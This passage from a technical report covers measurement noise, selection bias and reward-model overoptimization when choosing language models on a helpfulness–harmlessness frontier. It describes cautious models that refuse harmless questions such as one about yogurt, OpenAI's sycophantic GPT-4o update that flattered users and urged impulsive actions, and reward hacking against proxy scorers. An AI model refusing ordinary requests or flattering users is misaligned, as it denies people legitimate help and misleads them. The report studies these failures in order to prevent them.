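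*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the highest-scoring one. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 test examples, the share of the measured gain that was real matched the noise model's prediction.

The effect is large enough to matter on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, which scores models on 500 software engineering tasks. In the paper's snapshot of 173 models, two tied for first place at 79.2%, and an estimated 0.9 points of that score is luck. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

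### From one score to a whole frontier

With two objectives, noise can create a trade-off where none exists. Suppose 20 configurations all have true scores of 0.70 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and each score is measured with an independent error of standard deviation 0.02. On average, 3.6 of them will look undominated. The one with the highest measured helpfulness will average about (0.737, 0.70), and the one with the highest measured harmlessness about (0.70, 0.737). A developer looking at the plot would see a short frontier and might spend time choosing between configurations that are equally good.

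Measurement error also inflates hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), the true hypervolume is 0.49, but the measured one averages about 0.52 with five configurations, 0.54 with 20 and 0.56 with 100. By comparison, adding the real configuration f to configurations a–e raised the hypervolume by only 0.0054. A research team that tries 100 settings of its own method and five of a competitor's can therefore appear to have the better method even if the two are equally good.

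In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) observed this when they tuned a standard classifier on a credit dataset. The two objectives were precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the classifier flags). They selected the frontier on one part of the data, then re-measured the same configurations on another.

| Settings tried | Hypervolume on the selection data | On fresh data, optimistic | On fresh data, pessimistic |
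|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

The table has two columns for fresh data because some of the selected configurations dominate others on that data. The optimistic figure counts the best of them, and the pessimistic figure counts the worst, since a user who saw only the original scores might have picked one of those. Increasing the number of settings from 200 to 500 raised the hypervolume on the selection data but lowered the pessimistic figure by 0.034.

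Feurer and colleagues say one method is better than another only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this test, the classifier beat a simpler linear model after 200 settings, but neither beat the other after 500.

### A frontier that disappeared in the laboratory

Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, had the same problem with physical equipment. They used an evolutionary algorithm to shape laser pulses through 80 adjustable settings, aiming to ionize as many molecules as possible while keeping the pulses weak. The equipment never reproduced the settings exactly, so the same pulse gave different results each time. The algorithm kept the best measured results without measuring them again.

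The resulting frontier dominated the results from ordinary, unshaped pulses. When the researchers re-measured its points, the averages were much worse and no longer dominated those results. The frontier had also included an attractive knee, which appears to have been an outlier caused by noise. The outlier seemed to dominate its neighbors, which helped push real solutions out of the algorithm's archive. Repeated runs had shown that good solutions did exist in that area.

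In a second experiment, the algorithm re-measured its current solutions every ten rounds. The hypervolume dropped after some of these checks because lucky scores fell back to normal, but it kept rising overall. This time the researchers could reproduce the final frontier, and its hypervolume was 24.5% larger than that of the unshaped pulses. But in simulations on a simple test problem, re-measuring every round gave worse results than re-measuring every ten rounds.

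### Three errors and a corrected score

Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, distinguishes three ways in which noise can mislead someone choosing from a frontier:

- Exclusion: a good configuration looks dominated, so the developer never sees it.
- Inclusion: a dominated configuration looks undominated and stays on the list.
- Selection: the list is correct, but the errors in its scores lead the user to pick the wrong configuration.

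Suppose a user values helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The true totals are 1.40 for b and 1.43 for c, so c is better. If measurement error puts b at (0.87, 0.58), its measured total is 1.45, and the user picks it. An ordinary score for the set of models would record 1.45 for this user, but the user gets 1.40.

Branke's corrected version of R2, called nR2, counts what the user actually gets:

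nR2 = (1/m) × Σ_i U(t_j(i), λ_i)

j(i) = the j with the smallest U(r_j, λ_i)

Here m is the number of simulated users, λ_i is user i's set of weights, and U is a loss, so lower is better. Each user chooses a configuration using the measured scores r, and the formula then counts the loss at that configuration's true scores t.

Branke tested both scores on one fixed set of solutions, adding random errors of up to η in either direction. Some simulated users had weighted-sum preferences, and others had Tchebycheff preferences, which depend only on the worst weighted shortfall.

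| Noise η | R2, weighted sum | nR2, weighted sum | R2, Tchebycheff | nR2, Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 | 1.108 | 1.115 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 | 1.056 | 1.169 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 | 0.972 | 1.228 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 | 0.837 | 1.334 |

As the noise rises from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 for weighted-sum users appears to improve by 45%, although the solutions are the same in every row. The results these users actually get are 3.5% worse. So noise can greatly distort a published score while doing little harm to the people who choose from the frontier, though Tchebycheff users lose more in this example, about 20%.

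In simulations, researchers often avoid the problem by scoring an algorithm on the true values of the solutions it returns. Branke objects that this doesn't reward the algorithm for estimating those values accurately, even though users need accurate estimates to choose well. He also notes that it can be better to drop a configuration whose scores are very uncertain, even if it looks undominated.

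Calculating nR2 requires the true scores, which nobody has for a language model. Averages over a very large set of fresh prompts could approximate them. Branke leaves a corrected version of hypervolume to future work.

### How many samples a hypervolume estimate needs

HaM, the method that trains several models to maximize their joint hypervolume, estimates that volume from small batches of data. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

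J × K × √( log(J × K / δ) / (2B) )

where J is the number of objectives, K is the number of models and B is the batch size. Their experiments used five models and a batch size of 8. With two objectives and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × √(5.30/16), or about 5.8. The volume itself can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this batch size. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 26,500 samples, more than five times the 5,000 prompts in HaM's initial training set.

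HaM's estimates could still have been useful. The bound allows for all ten averages being wrong by a large amount at once, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Training also takes many steps, so random errors in individual batches partly cancel out. However, the bound covers only sampling error, and more samples don't correct a reward model that is wrong.

The frontiers in the HaM paper are also susceptible to selection bias. Each point is an average over a small cluster of prompts, so it is noisy, and the frontier keeps only the best of many points. This probably inflates the results of HaM and its competitors to a similar degree on the two-objective tasks, because each method supplied five models. But it favors eight heads over four when the paper compares HaM at different sizes, because eight heads produce twice as many points, so some of the improvement from adding heads may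 be luck.

### Measuring the selected models again

The simplest remedy is to select configurations on one set of prompts and report their scores on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the new scores are right on average. Xu and colleagues tried this on 14 benchmarks, choosing the leader on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The leader's original score was off by 2.38 points on average.

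The developer must not select again on the new prompts. Re-measuring five equally good finalists and reporting the best new score would again overstate performance, by 1.16 standard errors on average. Feurer and colleagues warn about a subtler version of this mistake, in which researchers re-measure every point and then delete those that are now dominated. A method could then gain an advantage by returning as many models as possible, because the good ones would be selected using the test data.

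Splitting the data also leaves fewer prompts for each stage. Xu and colleagues offer a correction that uses all of them, based on resampling. For SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Record how far the winner's score on this draw exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the results.
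4. Multiply by 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

The draws are smaller than the full test because the original ranking already contains some luck. With full-sized draws, small gaps between models that came from luck would count as real. In a smaller draw, the extra noise is large enough to hide those gaps. Across the 14 benchmarks, this correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

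The ranking is uncertain. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the same draws, and Xu and colleagues place 13 of the 173 models in an unresolved top group. A developer could similarly resample prompts, redraw the frontier each time, and count how often each configuration stays on it, although Xu and colleagues' proofs cover only rankings on a single score.

An ordinary confidence interval around a winner's score is centered too high, so it doesn't solve the problem. The interval also has to cover the right kind of variation. A company that will ship one trained model needs to know how that model's score varies across prompts. A researcher who claims that a training method is better also needs to repeat the training with different random seeds, because a single run can be lucky, as with the Arabic model that met its safety floor in two runs out of three.

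### Borrowing information from similar configurations

Repeated measurement can take too long. Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, wanted to find dangerous situations for self-driving cars in a simulator. Each run takes one or two minutes, and the distance between two cars can vary by several meters between identical runs. Running each of 1,000 scenarios five more times would add 80 to 160 hours, so they instead replace each result with a weighted average of the results from the most similar scenarios already tested. For a language model, the equivalent might be to average a checkpoint's scores with those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

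In *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) decide which configuration to test next using a statistical model that predicts scores from settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They use the model to draw many plausible sets of true scores for the configurations tested so far. For each set, they compute the frontier and the volume a new candidate would add, then average these volumes.

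An older method that treated the measured frontier as exact kept testing near points that had scored well by luck, and ended up with clusters of similar solutions. Using the statistical model's best guess for each score, without its uncertainty, also produced clusters. Averaging over the uncertainty gave a well-spread frontier, even when the standard deviation of the noise was 5% of each objective's range. Daulton and colleagues found that accounting for noise helped substantially in this kind of search, although some earlier researchers had concluded that it was best to ignore it. Jiang and colleagues apply the same averaging to the search for a single good compromise, where a lucky measurement could otherwise set a standard that no real configuration can beat.

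All these methods assume that similar settings give similar scores. That assumption may fail for language models, since a small change in the training weights can sometimes change the resulting model greatly. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example of a wrong model misleading its users. A straight-line model predicts outcomes accurately overall, and the analysts split their data properly, yet the option that scores best under the model achieves nothing. That option is extreme, and there is little data near it to reveal the model's error. A developer should therefore still test the chosen configuration directly.

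### Selection with a statistical guarantee

Some methods guarantee that the chosen configuration meets certain limits instead of trying to find the best one. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) does this in two stages. The first stage uses one part of the data to estimate the frontier, discards the configurations that are not on it, and orders the rest from most to least likely to meet the limits. The second stage tests them in that order on the other part of the data. A configuration passes if results as good as its own would have a probability of at most δ, say 10%, if it really broke a limit. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer can choose any configuration that passed.

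Testing many configurations would normally require a stricter standard for each, because every test is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids this. A bad configuration can then pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration that passes meets all the limits.

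Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used Pareto Testing to speed up the language model BERT on five text classification tasks while limiting the loss of accuracy. They had 6,480 configurations, each of which skipped different parts of the computation. The fastest configuration that appeared to meet the accuracy limit broke it more often than the allowed 10% of the time. Pareto Testing stayed within that rate, and the configurations it chose needed less computation than those chosen by the other methods with a guarantee.

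A model's measured score has to exceed a safety floor by a margin before a developer can be confident that the model meets the floor. To show with 95% confidence that a model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts, a developer needs a measured refusal rate of about 91.6% with 1,000 fresh prompts, or 90.5% with 10,000.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, extend the approach and apply it to choosing prompts for language models. With their version, developers can decide what to test first based on what they already expect, for example that longer and more detailed prompt templates are more reliable. They also show why the test has to include every limit. In a wireless network with limits on two kinds of delay, guaranteeing only one limit led to a breach of the other in more than 80% of runs, while Pareto Testing controlled both.

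The guarantee covers only the limits, so the chosen configuration may not be the most helpful one that qualifies, and the estimated frontier may still be wrong. If no configuration passes, the method selects nothing. The guarantee depends on the test prompts being a random sample of the prompts the model will face, which is hard to arrange when users are looking for ways around its refusals.

### Which rules are most exposed

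The harm from measurement noise depends on the selection rule. Suppose a developer measures configurations a to e, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.02 on every score.

| Rule | Choice on the true scores | How often noise changes it | Usual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor of 0.70 | c | less than 1% | d |
| Knee by the distance rule | c | about 15% | b |
| Weighted sum with k = 1 | c | about 23% | b |
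| Safety floor of 0.74 | c | about 31% | d |
| Knee by the bend at each point | b | more than 40% | c |

The bend rule is the most sensitive to measurement error. The bends at b and c differ by less than 4 degrees, while noise typically shifts that difference by about 18 degrees. Training more configurations makes this worse because it puts neighboring points closer together, and the same error changes the angle of a short line more than that of a long one.

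Measurement error fairly often changes which point the weighted sum selects, but little is lost. It can swap b and c because their totals are nearly equal, and a user who gets b instead of c loses only 0.03. A safety floor can lead to a larger loss. If measurement error puts c below a floor of 0.74, the developer picks d, which has 0.23 less helpfulness.

Random error can also make a model appear to meet a safety floor that it misses. Suppose a developer trains 20 configurations that each refuse 89% of harmful prompts, and measures each refusal rate with a standard error of one percentage point. Each configuration has a 16% chance of appearing to meet a 90% floor. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 97%. The developer can then ship a model that misses the floor, even when acting in good faith. Testing on fresh prompts is therefore more important for a safety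 floor than for the other selection rules, especially when many configurations score close to the floor.

Random error affects the distance rule, the ideal point and a hypervolume corner set by the worst scores in another way, because they rely on extreme scores, which are the most likely to be partly due to luck. A developer can reduce this problem by using more test prompts to measure the ends of the frontier, or by fixing the ranges and the corner before measuring anything.

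## How errors in the reward models misplace the frontier

Random errors shrink as a developer adds test prompts, but a reward model can also be wrong in the same direction every time. If a harmlessness reward model scores refusals too high, testing on 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000 only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score. New prompts don't remove the error either if the same reward model scores them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model gives scores that are at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use.

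Training makes these errors matter more because it favors responses with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. Overoptimization happens when training keeps raising a reward model's score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped rising or started to fall.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Researchers had often noticed this effect, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. This let them optimize a language model against a proxy and track the gold score, which they treated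 as the true reward.

One of their two ways of optimizing was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The larger n is, the further the chosen responses drift from what the language model would normally produce. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, puts a number on this drift. For best-of-n it is

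KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α sets how fast the true score rises at first and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It is back to zero at d = 10, so all the benefit of optimizing has gone, and beyond that the result is worse than no optimization at all. The proxy score keeps rising throughout.

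Those values describe a very good proxy, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues found that β is larger for smaller reward models. With β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or about 150 responses, and the true score there is only 1. The researchers chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed it on data with up to 60,000.

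With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d × (α − β × log d). It took much more KL divergence to rise and to fall than with best-of-n, so we can't use KL divergence to judge which of two methods has optimized too far. A larger language model started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the lost quality to ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the selection effect from the previous section makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. They think the true score falls mainly because of responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to answers far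 longer than people want.

### Limits set by data and by drift

The 2022 results didn't include a clear rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by treating alignment as the problem of picking the best of many responses with the help of M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the expected gain in true score can't exceed

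σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true scores across responses, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more drift can't raise this limit and may lower the true score. The researchers tested a simplified version, the square root of the smaller of K and log M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. This version explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

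Because of the logarithm, the limit set by the data rises slowly as more data is collected. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 21%. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 3,000 for harmlessness. The harmlessness data supports a KL divergence of about 8.7, against 13.3 for helpfulness. If every model in the sweep drifts equally far, the models at the cautious end of the frontier will overoptimize first.

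Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out exactly how much reward a model can gain for a given amount of drift. Their frontier has reward on one axis and KL divergence on the other, instead of helpfulness and harmlessness. If λ is the weight on the drift penalty in training, the largest possible gain is

λ × ( KL(base, aligned) + KL(aligned, base) )

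The sum appears because the KL divergence depends on which model comes first. When rewards are normally distributed, this formula reduces to σ × √(2K), which matches the drift limit that Aouad and colleagues found. For other distributions, the square root is only an approximation or an upper bound.

Before any training, a developer can estimate this frontier from about 1,000 responses per prompt. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the frontier at every level of drift, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. The tests used the same reward model for optimizing and scoring, so a method near the frontier is good at raising that model's score, even if the score is wrong.

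Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how training amplifies errors in the reward model. The ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates one response by 0.5, the error multiplies that response's probability relative to correctly scored responses by 1.6 at λ = 1 and by 148 at λ = 0.1.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way when drift increases.

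### Why the ends suffer most

When training uses a weighted sum of two rewards, each reward model's errors count in proportion to its weight. If the harmlessness model overrates a response by 0.5, again with λ = 0.1, the error makes that response 148 times as likely when harmlessness has all the weight, 12 times as likely when it has half, and 1.6 times as likely when it has a tenth. The ends of the frontier, where one reward model has nearly all the weight, are therefore likely to have the most inflated scores. Errors that both reward models share, such as high scores for long answers, are an exception because they have their full effect at every weighting.

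Suppose the harmlessness model overstates e by 0.20 and d by 0.05, and all the other scores for configurations a to e are right. The true scores are then (0.45, 0.83) for d and (0.15, 0.75) for e, so d dominates e. The hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is 0.6925 with the reward models' scores and 0.6595 with the true scores, a difference about six times as large as the gain from adding the real configuration f.

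| Rule | Choice on the reward models' scores | Choice on the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with k = 1 | c | c |
| Weighted sum with k = 10 | e | d |
| Knee by the distance rule | c | b |
| Safety floor of 0.70 | c | c |
| Safety floor of 0.85 | d | none |

The error does the most harm to customers who care most about safety. A company that values harmlessness ten times as much as helpfulness picks e, and gets a model that is both less helpful and less harmless than d. A company with a floor of 0.85 ships d, which falls below it. The knee moves even though the scores of b and c are correct, because the distance rule sets its scale from the ends of the frontier.

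### The same responses under other scorers

A held-out reward model, one not used in training, can reveal such errors. Lee and colleagues rescored all the responses that their method, MAESTRO, and its competitors had already generated, using a new reward model for each objective. The prompts came from BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, another collection of prompts for an assistant.

MAESTRO still had the outermost frontier on both. The Rewards-in-Context frontier fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the reward models that supplied its target scores instead of the qualities those models were meant to measure. Comparing the methods only on the training reward models would have overrated it.

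The new scores also revealed an error that affected every method. On HH-RLHF, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, but the held-out one scored them negatively. Such refusals are also unhelpful, so under the held-out scorers the harmlessness-heavy half of every HH-RLHF frontier got worse on both axes, as e does in the example above.

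The error barely affects the ranking of methods, because they all trained models against the same flawed reward model, but it matters a lot when choosing a model to ship. A developer who used the original scores to pick a very cautious model could end up with one that refuses to discuss harmless topics, such as yogurt, and is no safer than a less cautious model.

Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and should be refused. It is a fair way to compare methods on harmful prompts, but because it has no harmless ones, it can't show whether a harmlessness reward model rewards needless refusals. A good result on BeaverTails therefore doesn't mean that the reward model is sound.

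### Is the conflict in the values or in the scorers?

A straightforward answer to the yogurt question is both helpful and harmless, so the apparent trade-off came from the reward model. By contrast, people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the best answer to the question about animals to hunt for fun.

As mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues checked how often two reward models put responses in the same order. They used responses from a model they had not yet optimized for either objective. The reward models would agree 50% of the time by chance.

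| Prompts | Objectives | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% |
| BeaverTails | Humor and helpfulness | 35.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Humor and helpfulness | 38.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% |
| Reddit summaries, different quality scorer | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.8% |

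Humor conflicts with helpfulness less than harmlessness does. With the second quality scorer for summaries, the frontier almost disappeared. MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and even using a separate model for each weighting produced only a slight spread.

We can't tell from these figures where the conflict comes from, because each compares reward models for two different objectives. If the harmlessness model always scores refusals high and the helpfulness model always scores them low, agreement will be low whether or not the refusals are justified. The nearly equal figures for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are weak evidence that this happens. If the conflict came only from harmful requests, we might expect more agreement on HH-RLHF, where some questions are harmless, but HH-RLHF also contains many harmful prompts.

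In the summary results, replacing one quality scorer with another shrank the frontier from short to almost nonexistent, even though the task and the name of the objective stayed the same and agreement with the faithfulness scorer hardly changed. The length of a frontier therefore depends partly on the choice of reward model.

A more direct test would compare two reward models for the same objective on harmful and harmless prompts separately. If two harmlessness models give similar scores on prompts about bomb-making but different scores on prompts about yogurt, the trade-off on harmless prompts probably comes from the reward models.

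### Weak and strong scorers in image generation

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how often four reward models for image generators correctly predicted which of two images people preferred. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its text prompt, was right 60% of the time, not far above guessing. HPS was right 73% of the time, and ICT and HP about 88%. The researchers call CLIP and HPS weak and the other two strong.

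They then trained an image generator on CLIP alone and tracked all four scores.

| Reward model | Change after 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Ba and colleagues see this as an intrinsic conflict between matching the prompt and pleasing people. The timing suggests that overoptimization also played a part. In the first 200 steps, CLIP rose by 3.4% with almost no loss on the other scores. In the last 100 steps, it rose by only 0.7 points while HP fell by 3.4. Some of the improvement in matching the prompt was probably real, though, because ICT, a strong scorer, rose too.

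Averages can hide this kind of damage, so Ba and colleagues count how many images score higher than the original generator's image on all four reward models, and how many score lower on all four. After training on ICT alone, 7.7% of images scored higher on all four and 10.2% scored lower, even though the average score rose on three of the reward models and fell by only 0.2% on the fourth.

Training on ICT made 10.2% of images worse on all four counts, compared with 3.1% for HPS, the weaker scorer. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of existing images is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a generator trains against it.

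In the same study, human judgments contradicted the ranking given by the HPS score. The generator trained on HPS beat the original on that score for 88% of prompts, while Ba and colleagues' method did so for only 62%. But when ten people compared images from the two, they preferred Ba and colleagues' method 74% of the time. That method sets a separate target for each prompt and stops using a weak reward model once images start to deteriorate.

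### A release that passed its metrics

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In this report's terms, the company had changed the exchange rate between its objectives and moved to a new operating point, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

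Before release, the new model's scores on standard test sets were fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. With positive metrics and only a few people's impressions against the update, OpenAI chose to launch it, and later called this the wrong decision.

This case is harder to fix than the yogurt one because part of the favorable evidence came from people. Someone who enjoys flattery may rate a flattering response highly, both in the training data and in the test before release. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that human labels can differ from what people really want, and that their experiments did not capture this source of overoptimization. A second reward model trained on the same kind of ratings would probably have scored the update favorably too.

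### Held-out scorers and ensembles

Held-out scorers require little extra work, because the responses already exist. They are most informative when they disagree with the training scorers, as they did about yogurt. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have learned the same mistake from similar data. Suppose the training scorer overstates e's harmlessness by 0.20 and the held-out scorer overstates it by 0.15. Re-scoring then lowers e's score only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.90, when the true score is 0.75. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their gold-model experiments might not carry over to real use.

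Picking the most accurate reward model as the held-out scorer helps only somewhat. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately reversed labels. They treated each in turn as the truth and optimized language models against the others. More accurate reward models generally led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would be a perfect match. But language models optimized against equally accurate reward models could perform quite differently. Accuracy predicted results better when the test compared more responses per prompt, even with the same annotation budget.

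An ensemble uses several reward models together during training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining five of them:

- the average score;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

A later study ran experiments like Gao and colleagues' and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

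With best-of-n, using either the lowest score or the penalized average across several reward models prevented overoptimization. The plain average didn't when some labels were wrong, because one badly mistaken reward model can still pull it up. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

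Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when n reward models are averaged, the gap between the result and ideal training shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, and the paper leaves systematic bias, which is the problem here, to future work. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data and varied only the random seed. Five harmlessness models made this way might all score refusing the yogurt question too highly, and then even the lowest of the five scores would be too high. An ensemble is more likely to reveal such an error if its members were trained on data from different annotators and different kinds of prompts.

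### Stopping earlier and collecting new judgments

Developers can also limit how far training goes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier method that estimates the score at which a reward model stops tracking a gold model. The method's designers repeat the search several times, keep the most cautious estimate, and then train the language model to reach that score without exceeding it. With two objectives, this would give each reward model its own ceiling and keep the ends of the frontier from extending far beyond the range where the scores are meaningful. Finding the ceiling requires comparing the reward model with a better standard, which for a real chatbot means human judgments.

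Collecting new judgments during training also helps, because they cover the unusual responses that training has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final true score by β × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* survey also reports that retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller improvements each time.

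### Human audits of the selected model

People can't read every response from every configuration, but they can examine the configuration a developer wants to ship. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. In the Arabic refusal study, a few hundred human-labeled responses were enough to reveal a sizable bias in the judge.

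The audit should include the neighboring configurations. If people compare responses from c and b on 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, the standard error on the share preferring c is about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a clear preference. If c fails the audit, the developer already knows whether b is better. For a model near the cautious end, auditors should also read its refusals of harmless prompts, where the reward models' errors are likely to be largest.

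The questions people are asked matter as much as the number of people asked. Users who tried the sycophantic update seemed to like it, so they would probably have favored it again if asked which response they preferred. Asking them whether a response agreed with something false or encouraged a rash decision might have exposed the problem. Since the rollback, OpenAI has committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

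A developer can use an audit to reject bad models, but can only choose among models that have already been trained. If a flawed harmlessness reward model has steered every cautious configuration toward refusing harmless questions, the developer has to correct the reward model and train again to get a cautious model that answers them.
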